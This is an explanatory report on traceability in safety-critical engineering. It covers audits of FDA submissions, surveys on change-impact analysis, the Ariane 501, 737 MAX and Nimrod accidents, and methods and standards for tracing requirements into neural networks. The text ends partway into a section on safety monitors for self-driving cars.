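In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) evaluated the trace data in ten submissions that medical device manufacturers had prepared for the FDA. They found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for the FDA's reviewers to judge a product's safety in reasonable time. In their view, such data is supposed to create confidence in a product but often casts doubt on it.

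Rempel adds that all the manufacturers had tried to satisfy the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions still had serious deficiencies. Some paths and links were missing, and others were redundant. Some links were at the wrong level of detail, which made their purpose very difficult to understand. For example, a link from a 40-page requirements chapter to a folder of 300 tests may be correct, but a reviewer who wants to know which test covers the overdose alarm still has to read everything.

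Ten submissions is also a small sample. FDA reviewers can ask for more information after a manufacturer submits its records, so these records may have improved before the FDA approved any of the devices. Still, the finding shows that gaps occur even when manufacturers know a regulator will read their records.

Rempel thinks the trouble starts early, because teams rarely plan their trace links, often add them as an afterthought, and make mistakes in them that nobody notices. He wants software to repeat the audit whenever the project changes. This is partly because of what engineers call the *big freeze*, when companies avoid changing a certified product because assessing it again costs so much. An automatic audit would make the check cheaper, though it too would miss any link that nobody expected.

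### How engineers analyse the effects of a change

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) asked engineers how they analyse the effects of changes on safety evidence. The survey received 97 usable responses from people in 28 countries and 16 industries, with aerospace the most common. Most respondents had at least five years or five projects of experience with this kind of analysis.

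Survey respondents rated how much their tools helped when an item of each type changed. "Fully manual" meant reading documents and asking colleagues. The next level up was a search tool or a well-organised archive. Above that, tools suggested or determined which items were affected.

| What changed | Fully manual | Tools suggest or determine what is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability records | 25% | 48% |
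| Source code | 32% | 52% |
| Requirements | 40% | 26% |
| Safety analysis results | 41% | 36% |
| Safety cases | 56% | 16% |
| Information about reused components | 59% | 10% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 11% |

The bottom two rows are worrying because engineers have the least help with these changes. New camera firmware in the night-braking car, for example, changes a component from outside and undermines an assumption about what the images look like. Researchers and toolmakers give source code the most attention, and de la Vara and colleagues wonder whether another tool for it should be a priority.

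The respondents named 98 different tools. Many were in-house programs, and Excel and Word were also common. Respondents named only two commercial tools for more than half of the item types, and one of those had a single user among them.

Insufficient tool support was the most frequent complaint. Half of the 90 people who answered that question had met it in most or all of their projects. Thirty-seven percent had met insufficient trace links that often, and only 5 people had never had that problem. Other respondents complained that existing links were too coarse to show what a change would affect. One wrote that when a link has no explanation, it is hard to tell whether a change undermines the reasoning behind the link. Verocel's written commentaries were meant to solve this problem.

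Buying better tools may help less than these complaints suggest. People with more automation complained about their tools almost as often as people with less (the average correlation was −0.15). Experience didn't help much either. De la Vara and colleagues suggest that good tools would have to list what a change might affect and also guide an engineer through handling it.

They are most concerned about safety cases. A safety case refers to hundreds of other items, so it should change often. Yet 29% of respondents said that changes elsewhere had affected the safety case in few or none of their projects, and the answers showed no strong correlation between changes to other items and changes to the safety case. Teams might write the safety case last, when everything else has settled, or the changes might not have mattered to the argument. Engineers might also be changing the system without updating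 the safety case. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, but the accident reports below include a clear example of the last one.

The answers date from the winter of 2013–14, and one respondent remarked that automation was increasing. De la Vara and colleagues recruited people mainly through LinkedIn groups and mailing lists about safety, so the respondents probably cared more about the subject than the average engineer. That would make the real state of practice worse than the survey suggests. (One respondent had analysed the effects of changes after an accident. De la Vara and colleagues guess that people do this more thoroughly than usual, because nobody wants the blame for a second one.)

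### Why teams don't record links

*Why don't we trace?* (Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, 2023) surveyed 55 software practitioners and interviewed 14, eight of whom had also answered the survey. Of those who answered each question, 86% considered traceability highly important and 80% called its cost the main obstacle, but only 37% thought the cost outweighed the benefit.

Most people seem to think tracing is worth the money, and the interviews suggest that they don't do more of it because the costs and benefits go to different people. A product owner at a small retail software firm told Ruiz and colleagues that he was one of the few employees who experienced both. Developers have to add the links, while support staff may use them to track down a fault years later. A web developer said the costs were much more apparent to him than the benefits, which he called minimal or unknown.

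Some of the interviews also help to explain which links go missing:

- A product owner at a financial firm said that planned features are fairly easy to trace to their origin. But when the team notices that something needs fixing and fixes it, there is "zero traceability".
- A telecommunications developer needed links to documents outside the company, and his tools didn't have permission to reach them.
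- A project manager in the car industry said that no manager would complain at first if a project skipped its links. If the system was highly safety-critical, a safety assessment would eventually expose the omission.

Gaps in the record probably cluster around urgent fixes and suppliers, where unexpected dependencies are also most likely to appear, so auditors should check those parts most closely.

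Twenty of the 55 survey respondents worked on safety-critical software. Their answers about obstacles didn't differ significantly from everyone else's, and Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the type of software doesn't seem to matter. But with groups this small, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. For instance, 66% of the safety-critical group said their tracing was mostly improvised, against 48% of the others. If the difference is real, safety-critical teams improvise more, even though certification rules are supposed to make them improvise less.

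Among people who recorded links for safety-critical systems, 65% did so because somebody required it and 47% because they expected it to help. For other software, 40% cited a requirement and 66% an expected benefit. These differences, too, could be due to chance. But an engineer who adds links to satisfy an auditor has little reason to check that they are right.

Several interviewees wanted more automation for the dull parts of the work but didn't expect software to take over completely. One linked tasks by copying web addresses from card to card by hand. The car-industry manager had supervised a doctoral student who tried to derive links between requirements and tests automatically, but the program produced too many false links to be usable.

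### Do missing links make software worse?

These findings matter mainly if missing links make software worse. The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment by Alexander Egyed and Patrick Mäder, who also co-authored the 2014 audit with Rempel. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) briefly summarizes the experiment.

The experiment had 71 subjects, who worked on real changes to two existing programs, one for project scheduling and one for medical records. They had trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on whether they understood the problem rather than on programming skill. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 1.5 times as many correct solutions.

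Mäder and Egyed's *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?* describes an earlier experiment with 52 subjects, also on maintenance tasks in two programs written by other people. The samples may overlap, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In a follow-up study, published in full in 2017, Rempel and Mäder examined 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. They identified four development activities that use trace links and measured how completely each component's links supported each activity. They compared these measures with the number of defects in the component. For three of the four activities, components with more complete links had fewer defects.

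Mäder writes that traceability "significantly affects" the defect rate, but the open-source data can't establish that. Careful programmers probably record more links and also make fewer mistakes, so the links could be a sign of quality without causing it. Researchers can adjust for measured differences such as size, but nobody has a good measure of how careful a programmer is.

The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which tasks came with links. The subjects were no more careful on those tasks, so the difference in results must come from the links or from chance. Only the experiment, then, supports the conclusion that links *cause* better work. The open-source study is still useful because it shows a pattern consistent with that conclusion in large projects, where people were doing their ordinary work.

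This result is hard to apply to safety work. The subjects didn't know the programs, and links help a stranger more than someone who wrote the code last month. More importantly, the experiment compared tasks with links to tasks without any, whereas a safety engineer usually has a mostly complete record. An engineer with no links knows she has to search, but one with 95% of them may follow those, find nothing wrong and stop. A partial record could therefore be worse than the experiment suggests, or even worse than no record for a dependency it omits. Removing a few links from a good record without telling the subjects would test this directly.

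### Three accidents and the links that failed

Accident investigators can trace a single failure back to the document where the record went wrong, which no survey can do. But they can't tell how often missing links cause accidents, because they don't investigate projects that had equally poor records and no accident. If most projects have gaps, investigators will find gaps after most accidents, whatever the cause, so a gap is informative only if they can also show how it contributed.

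The missing links in the three accidents below could largely have been found beforehand. In each case, somebody had already noticed the relevant fact, or at least asked about it, but it didn't reach the people who needed it or the documents that should have recorded it.

#### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software function that aligned the system before launch had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement that allowed a countdown to restart quickly after a late hold.

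During the flight, this useless function began converting a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too big, so the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

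The engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, judging that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This judgement held for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast.

The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the reference system's specification. The link failed there, because the supplier then had no requirement to test the old software against that trajectory. When engineers ran this test after the accident, the software failed in the same way as it had in flight. The same test before the flight would very probably have saved the rocket.

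The board also found that nothing in the source code pointed to the reason for leaving three conversions unprotected. The reason was documented elsewhere, but the board judged that the volume of documents had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers. A comment above the conversion, such as "safe for Ariane 4 trajectories only", might have been enough to alert them.

Tracing the alignment function up to its original requirement could also have helped, because that requirement concerned the countdown and didn't apply to Ariane 5. Under DO-178C's rules for deactivated code, the developers would then have had to prevent the function from running in flight. The Ariane team kept it because the software had worked well on Ariane 4 and they were reluctant to change it. Such reluctance is usually sensible, but the software's good record came from a different rocket. De la Vara and colleagues cite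 Ariane 5 when they discuss assumptions and operating conditions, the category with the least automation in their survey.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, a flight-control function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A wrong reading from one angle sensor could then activate MCAS, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected the stabiliser.

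Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unintended activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also caused the control column to shake and the speed and altitude readings to disagree, so the crews had several alarms to interpret at once.

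In 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately reviewed its assumptions or updated its safety and hazard assessments as the design of MCAS changed. Information about MCAS was spread over many documents, and Boeing didn't evaluate MCAS as one complete function in the papers it submitted to the FAA.

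In the terms used for the night-braking car, the link from the hazard rating to the design was out of date, because MCAS had become much more powerful since it was assessed. This was a fairly ordinary failure of impact analysis. The rules already required the company to reconsider the safety assessment after a change. Better trace links might have flagged the rating when the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but they wouldn't have fixed the assumption about pilots, which was doubtful from the start.

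In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle sensor. A committee of the US House of Representatives later made the email public. The email wasn't a trace link, so nothing obliged anyone to return to the question when the design changed.

The investigators also criticised the reliance on one sensor, the pressure to avoid extra pilot training, and how the FAA had delegated work to Boeing, so documentation alone does not explain these accidents. A complete set of links would have made the danger easier to see, but someone would still have had to be willing to act on it.

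#### The Nimrod

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct beside one of the tanks.

The danger built up through changes over 20 years. One part of the duct dated from 1969, and an extension from 1979 kept it hot for more of the flight. Permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, added in 1989, created a new way for fuel to escape. The Nimrod Review, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, treated all three as design flaws. Someone reviewing each change separately could easily have missed the combined danger.

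The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced with the Ministry of Defence's project team between 2001 and 2005. The company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find hazards like this one, and it listed the fire hazard from the duct as number H73.

BAE Systems presented its part of the work as complete in 2004, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team then had to deal with the rest and rated H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that this rating was plainly wrong and that the safety case had been a "paperwork" exercise.

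The failed link here is between a hazard and the evidence that it has been controlled. Unlike the gap in the camera firmware, this one was visible in the record, which listed hazards as "open", and a short script could have counted them. But the people who accepted the safety case didn't examine it closely enough, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

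Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That belief relied on service history without applying any of the conditions that DO-178C sets for doing so. Nobody asked whether the past flying hours included enough air-to-air refuelling, or whether the aircraft had changed since. To people who already assume an aircraft is safe, an open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would start by looking for what could go wrong.

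## Tracing requirements into learned components

In all three accidents, people had written every item on the broken path, so an engineer with the right documents could have followed it. Training, however, produces millions of weights that nobody wrote or can read. The 2017 workshop proceedings that Antoniol and colleagues collected include a contribution on safety-critical systems "with Traces Ending in Deep Neural Networks", and most links still end at the network. Some researchers have tried to extend the links into the network, while regulators have mostly asked for better links around it.

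### What replaces the missing items

Aravantinos and Diehl took the items that DO-178C calls for and looked for a counterpart to each in a project that trains a neural network. System requirements and high-level requirements have counterparts, because somebody has to decide what a detector is for, whatever technology it uses.

Learned components have no low-level requirements to trace. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could break "find the pedestrian in this image" into steps detailed enough to program, they could write the program by hand and wouldn't need a neural network. Computer vision engineers tried writing such programs for decades, and neural networks then outperformed their programs.

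Aravantinos and Diehl replace low-level requirements with everything the training software needs to produce the network. These inputs are the training data, the network architecture (the layout of its operations) and the *learning configuration*, which includes the loss function, training settings, random seeds, and versions of the training software and hardware. Together, they should uniquely determine the trained network.

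| Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| System and high-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | A hand-written program that runs the layers, and a file of weights |
| Tests against high-level requirements | Validation and test data, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
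| Tests against low-level requirements | None |
| Executable program | The same |

Some of the new links are easy to record. Noting which dataset version produced which weights takes seconds, and Aravantinos and Diehl recommend it because developers easily lose track.

Training data and settings only partly replace low-level requirements. Programmers write code from low-level requirements, and reviewers use them to judge whether that code will meet the high-level requirements. The training software can produce a network from the data and settings, but a reviewer can't look through 100,000 images and work out how the network will behave. Aravantinos and Diehl also assume that the dataset never changes, which they admit is unrealistic for automated driving.

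### The domain coverage model

Suppose a detector is required to recognise obstacles in urban areas. Engineers could link every image in the dataset to this requirement, but since all the images are urban, the link would not justify any particular one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose adding a *domain coverage model* between the requirement and the data. It divides the subject of the requirement into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to the part it shows, and each part links to the requirement.

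An engineer can then find parts without images and images that belong to no part. Writing the model can also expose disagreements about the requirement, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban. SMIRK's data requirements, which specify pedestrian types, angles and distances, serve much the same purpose.

The main difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the domain. If 100,000 night images all link to one part called "night", the links carry no information. Five conditions with four values each give 1,024 parts with about 98 images each, which people could review. Ten such conditions give over a million parts, at least 90% of which must have no images. Aravantinos and Diehl don't say how many images per part are too many or too few. They expect engineers to settle the level of detail once they have seen some of the data. This is practical but risky, because engineers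 who define the parts after seeing the images will tend to define parts that the images already cover.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply a similar idea to test and field results. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with strong wind, and keep a separate record for each. In the simplest case, *s* successes and *f* failures give:

belief that the component is safe = *s* / (*s* + *f* + *W*)

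uncertainty = *W* / (*s* + *f* + *W*)

The constant *W* sets how much evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty, and is typically 2 when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose a detector has 9,998 successes on dry days, 8 on rainy nights and no failures. The uncertainty is 0.0002 for dry days and 0.2 for rainy nights. A single record for all conditions would give 0.0002, which hides the higher uncertainty on rainy nights. When Herd and colleagues tried the method on a detector trained on road images, the separate records exposed weaknesses and data gaps that a single record had masked.

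The method assumes that the failure rate stays roughly constant within each situation. New camera firmware could change the failure rate on rainy nights, but the old successes would still count as evidence unless somebody had listed the firmware version as a condition.

### Design trials as links

The network's architecture and learning configuration don't follow from a requirement either. Engineers try a design, test it and try another. Often the only justification for a version is that it did better than the one before, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording that improvement. The engineers choose one metric for the project, under which mistaking a car for a pedestrian might be acceptable but the reverse would not. They link each new version to the previous one, record the metric values for both, and explain why they made the change. If they later change the metric, they must recheck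 the whole chain of versions.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer can cheat by presenting the final version as the first attempt. They consider requiring every chain to start from an approved simple network and proceed in small steps, such as one extra layer at a time. But some designs improve only after several additions, so this rule could block good networks. A complete chain might also reveal trade secrets to other companies working on the same car or aircraft.

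Hidden trials also make a test result look better than it is. Suppose engineers train 100 versions that all have a true miss rate of 7.5%, slightly above SMIRK's limit of 7%, and score each version on 1,000 pedestrians. The versions miss 75 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version misses about 54, or 5.4%, and appears to pass. In practice, different versions tend to miss the same pedestrians, which makes the effect smaller. A reviewer needs to know about the 100 trials to discount the 5.4%. Keeping a separate test set for the final score prevents this problem, but only if the engineers use that set once.

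### The same data can produce different behaviour

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, and they printed the anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer liked the pragmatic approach. Another complained that each main idea got about half a page and that the paper offered no concrete metric. The most serious objection was that links from requirements to training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. (The same reviewer called the links between versions and metric values an excellent combination of design and testing traceability.)

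The objection is correct. Trace links to ordinary code at least lead a reviewer to something she can read, though they don't prove that the code is right either.

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) trained several networks on the same data to suggest a car's next move on a motorway. The safety requirement was that a network should never suggest a fast move to the left when another vehicle was there. They first checked that the training data contained no such move, then calculated the highest leftward speed that each network could suggest in that situation. The calculation finished for five networks, with results from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all the networks met the requirement. A trace record would have linked the same requirement to the same checked dataset for every network, whether or not that network met the requirement.

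The calculation is the closest anyone has come to directly linking a requirement to a set of weights. Cheng and colleagues translated each network into a set of equations and inequalities, and a solver searched for the worst possible case. This gives a proof about the weights themselves, but the solving time rises quickly with network size. The solver took 5 seconds for a network with four layers of 10 neurons and 3.7 hours for one with four layers of 50. With four layers of 60, it ran out of time before finding the maximum, although it proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second.

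Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017, but they still need the requirement written as a formula. This is possible for "a vehicle is on the left" when the network receives the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

### Standards and regulations in late 2026

None of the four main sources of guidance for learned components requires a link from a requirement to particular weights. In aviation, EASA has developed *learning assurance*, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. The University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the safety case for a learned component, in 2021.

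| Guidance | Links it calls for | Behaviour that no requirement describes |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | From operating conditions to data, and from raw data through training to the deployed model | Robustness tests, bounds on the error with new data, and extra safeguards where engineers can't explain the model |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | From system requirements to the learned component, its data, the trained model and the version in the aircraft | Limits on its effects at system level, and no use above level C |
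| ISO/PAS 8800 | From vehicle safety requirements to requirements for the AI system and its data, and then to evidence | A search for weaknesses before release, and monitoring afterwards |
| AMLAS | From system safety requirements to requirements for the component, its data, the model and its tests | A log of erroneous behaviour, and a system designed to tolerate it |

#### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

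EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence in the result of training. Developers must have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and the component must meet its requirements, generalize to new data and be robust.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and up again through the tests. EASA adds another V for learning, which makes a W. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the process from the viewpoint of three aerospace companies. In outline, engineers do the following:

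1. They write requirements for the learned component and define its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect, label and check data for those conditions.
3. They train the model and record how they produced each version.
4. They verify the trained model on independent data.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted model and test the whole system against its requirements.

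The conversion in step 5 creates a dependency that developers could easily miss. Aircraft computers are much less powerful than the machines used for training, so engineers may round the weights to fewer digits. The results from step 4 then describe a slightly different model from the one that flies. EASA wants developers to document every such change and show that it doesn't make the model worse. They must also analyze the impact of any change to the aircraft's computer.

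Another objective asks for a numerical bound on the model's performance with new data. One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a detector misses a share *m* of *n* independent pedestrian images, then with 95% confidence its true miss rate is at most

*m* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 images, the square-root term adds about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured miss rate of 0.31% would support a claimed miss rate of about 1.5%. This holds only if future images come from the same distribution as the test images, which they don't if the camera's firmware has changed the pictures.

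In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that it may be hard to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down through a design, as developers do for conventional systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds the guidance thin on this point. It describes a remaining challenge in getting from the operating conditions of the whole system to those of the learned component, and then to the neural networks, with traceability between them.

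For now, EASA accepts learned components only below levels A and B, and its guidance isn't yet law. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A draft from EASA (2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to operations with no human present. Comments were due by 12 August.

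#### ARP6983/ED-324

The joint standard committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), state that the low-level design a machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs". The draft standard deals with this mainly by restricting where people may use such a design. Engineers can't use the standard for a function if their analysis of what could happen when it fails calls for level A or B. The model must also be trained on labelled examples before deployment and stay fixed afterwards.

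The draft treats the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, the *machine learning constituent*. If that unit included the processing inside the night-braking car's camera, new firmware would be a change to the unit. Otherwise, the firmware might be overlooked, because the committee plans to treat supporting hardware, including sensors, as ordinary hardware that fails at random, and a firmware update that makes pictures cleaner is not a random failure.

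Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model rather than the model they deploy. The FAA wants requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The old argument about process compliance has more force here, because a careful process can still produce networks that behave differently, as the motorway experiment showed.

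The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The worked examples should follow by June 2027.

#### ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), an information report with no mandatory requirements, describes ISO/PAS 8800 as focusing on safety throughout an AI system's life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. ISO 21448 is a good starting point for learned components because a detector that misses a child in a dark coat may be running exactly as its developers built it. Engineers look for such weaknesses, trace them to possible causes in the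 data or model, and watch for new ones after release, but they can only trace the weaknesses they have found.

AMLAS has six stages, which cover the scope of the safety case, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Together they produce 34 items, including a log in which developers explain their design choices, similar to Aravantinos and Diehl's record of trials. Under AMLAS, developers also justify why the data requirements are sufficient to meet the component's safety requirements. A reviewer can challenge this written reasoning, which a trace link alone does not provide.

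### Three demonstrations

#### A runway sign classifier

Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues avoided much of the problem by choosing a function that can't do much harm. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), they started from the exemptions at level D, which cover low-level requirements, code tracing and structural coverage, all things a neural network can't supply. They concluded that a learned component could meet every remaining objective, given certain assumptions about how developers train it.

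Dmitriev and colleagues tested this on a system that recognises the signs beside runways and taxiways. They demonstrated compliance with level D for its simplest form, which shows pilots the signs it has detected. The links run directly from the requirements to tests of the finished program, and no requirement has to be linked to a weight.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) then raises the system to level C. This version can warn the crew or brake automatically, for example if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. At level C, the rules do require low-level requirements and statement coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues used two different neural networks to check the same signs, a standard form of redundancy. Aviation's system-level guidance allows two sufficiently independent level D items to support a level C function together.

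Using two networks doesn't restore the missing links, but the design can make them matter less if the networks fail independently. Suppose, hypothetically, that each network misses 1% of signs. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same sign about once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each network's misses have a shared cause, such as snow covering the sign, both miss it about once in 1,000. Different architectures don't help if both training sets lack snow, so the safety argument also needs evidence that the data are independent.

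This was a research case study, so it can't show that a regulator would accept the same argument for a real aircraft. It also leaves out levels A and B, and a more ambitious version of the classifier that would help an aircraft taxi by itself.

#### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

A second example has progressed further with a regulator. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and deliberately chose a level D function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved *issue paper*, the document it uses to settle unusual certification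 questions.

The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Engineers can therefore presumably run the algorithm to get the right answer for any flight they choose, and check how far the network's answer differs. A team building a pedestrian detector has no such algorithm and depends on people or a simulator to supply the right answers.

#### SMIRK

SMIRK has the fullest public set of traceability links. Borg and colleagues produced all 34 items in AMLAS and released them with the software under an open-source licence. An outsider can therefore trace the braking requirement all the way to the test results, which is rarely possible with a commercial product.

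SMIRK met the two limits described earlier, on missed pedestrians and false detections, but the traceability links do not show why the detector gets a given image right or wrong.

SMIRK was tested only in a simulator, so there is no evidence that the 0.31% miss rate would hold for real people on a real road. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the learned component in a system that assists a driver, so a carmaker would need further evidence about the brakes, the driver and the rest of the car.

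### Links inside the model

Aravantinos and Diehl also considered linking each weight to the training images that influenced it most. They rejected the idea because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the link. The year before, Cheng and colleagues proposed linking each neuron to the feature that activates it, but found that the available methods could do this only partially. Researchers have since made progress on both ideas.

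#### From outputs to training data

*Training-data attribution* estimates how an output would change if certain examples had not been in the training data. The obvious method is to remove an example and train again, but nobody can do this for every example in a large dataset. *Influence functions* approximate the answer. For a network with weights θ, trained on *n* examples, removing example *z* changes an output *f* by roughly:

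(1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

∇*L*(*z*, θ) describes how the loss on the example changes with the weights, and ∇*f*(θ) describes how the output changes with them. *H* is the curvature of the total loss, which determines how far the weights would move if the example were left out.

The approximation is reliable for simple models but often poor for large neural networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that estimates from earlier methods often correlate only weakly with the actual effect of removing the data. Its method is nearly exact because it calculates that effect through the entire training run. However, developers must be able to repeat the run exactly, and each output they want to explain needs its own compute-intensive calculation.

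Even an accurate estimate of influence may not lead a reviewer to the text that states a fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) traced facts that a language model produced back to its training text. Their method was better than keyword search at finding text that influenced the model, but keyword search was better at finding text that stated the fact. A reviewer could therefore easily be wrong to assume that the most influential passage is the source of a statement.

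For the night-braking car, attribution could help after a failure. If the detector misses a child and the most influential images are mislabeled, engineers know what to correct. But attribution can rank only the examples in the dataset. If the dataset has no images of children at night, the method will still return a list of influential images, and engineers won't be able to tell from that list that the important ones are missing.

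#### From neurons to meanings

*Interpretability* research tries to determine what a network computes internally. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to break the first network's activity down into *features*, each ideally with one meaning. A feature that responded only to pedestrians could serve as a trace link between a requirement about pedestrians and part of the model.

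A link from a requirement to a learned component would have to be stable, and there is evidence against that. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) extracted features from the same language model several times, changing only the random starting point. In one of their experiments, only about 30% of the features appeared in different runs. Two teams documenting the same model could therefore list largely different features.

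Completeness is another problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a substitute for a language model out of readable features to follow a calculation from the prompt to the answer. The substitute predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. In a companion study of a larger model, Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That was an advance on having no explanation, but an auditor checking a model for unrequested behaviour would have had no answer for most prompts.

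These results are from 2025 and mostly concern language models, so they may understate what current methods can do, especially with a small image network. They still suggest treating an internal explanation, such as a feature's label, as a hypothesis to test rather than as evidence. For example, an engineer can suppress the supposed pedestrian feature, check whether the detector stops finding pedestrians, and use that result as evidence.

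#### Contracts around the model

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) proposes putting the explicit links at the model's boundary instead. Engineers would write a *contract* for each learned component, stating the conditions the component assumes, such as sensor data quality, and the properties its outputs should have. If the conditions didn't hold, the component would report that its answer is unknown or unreliable.

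A contract for the night-braking detector could specify how much grain to expect in a dark image. A small conventional program in the car could then measure the grain and flag the new firmware on the first night, without anyone understanding the detector's weights. Somebody would still have to realise that grain mattered and write it into the contract. Zheng and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a finished method, and they list checking whether such simplified descriptions match reality among the unsolved problems.

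## Experiments on whether evidence survives a model update

Engineers can't tell from a network's weights which behaviours an update has changed, but they can test the old and new versions side by side. Researchers have done this for a simulated car and dozens of language models. Their results show how badly the old test report could mislead a developer who still relied on it.

### A better driver with the same monitor

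Designers of self-driving cars often pair the learned driving network with a *safety monitor*, a simpler system that brakes when a crash is imminent. This seems to make frequent updates affordable. Engineers measure the monitor's *coverage* once, meaning the share of would-be crashes that it prevents. After each update, they measure only how often the new network would crash on its own, and multiply:

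crash rate of the car = crash rate of the network alone × (1 − coverage)

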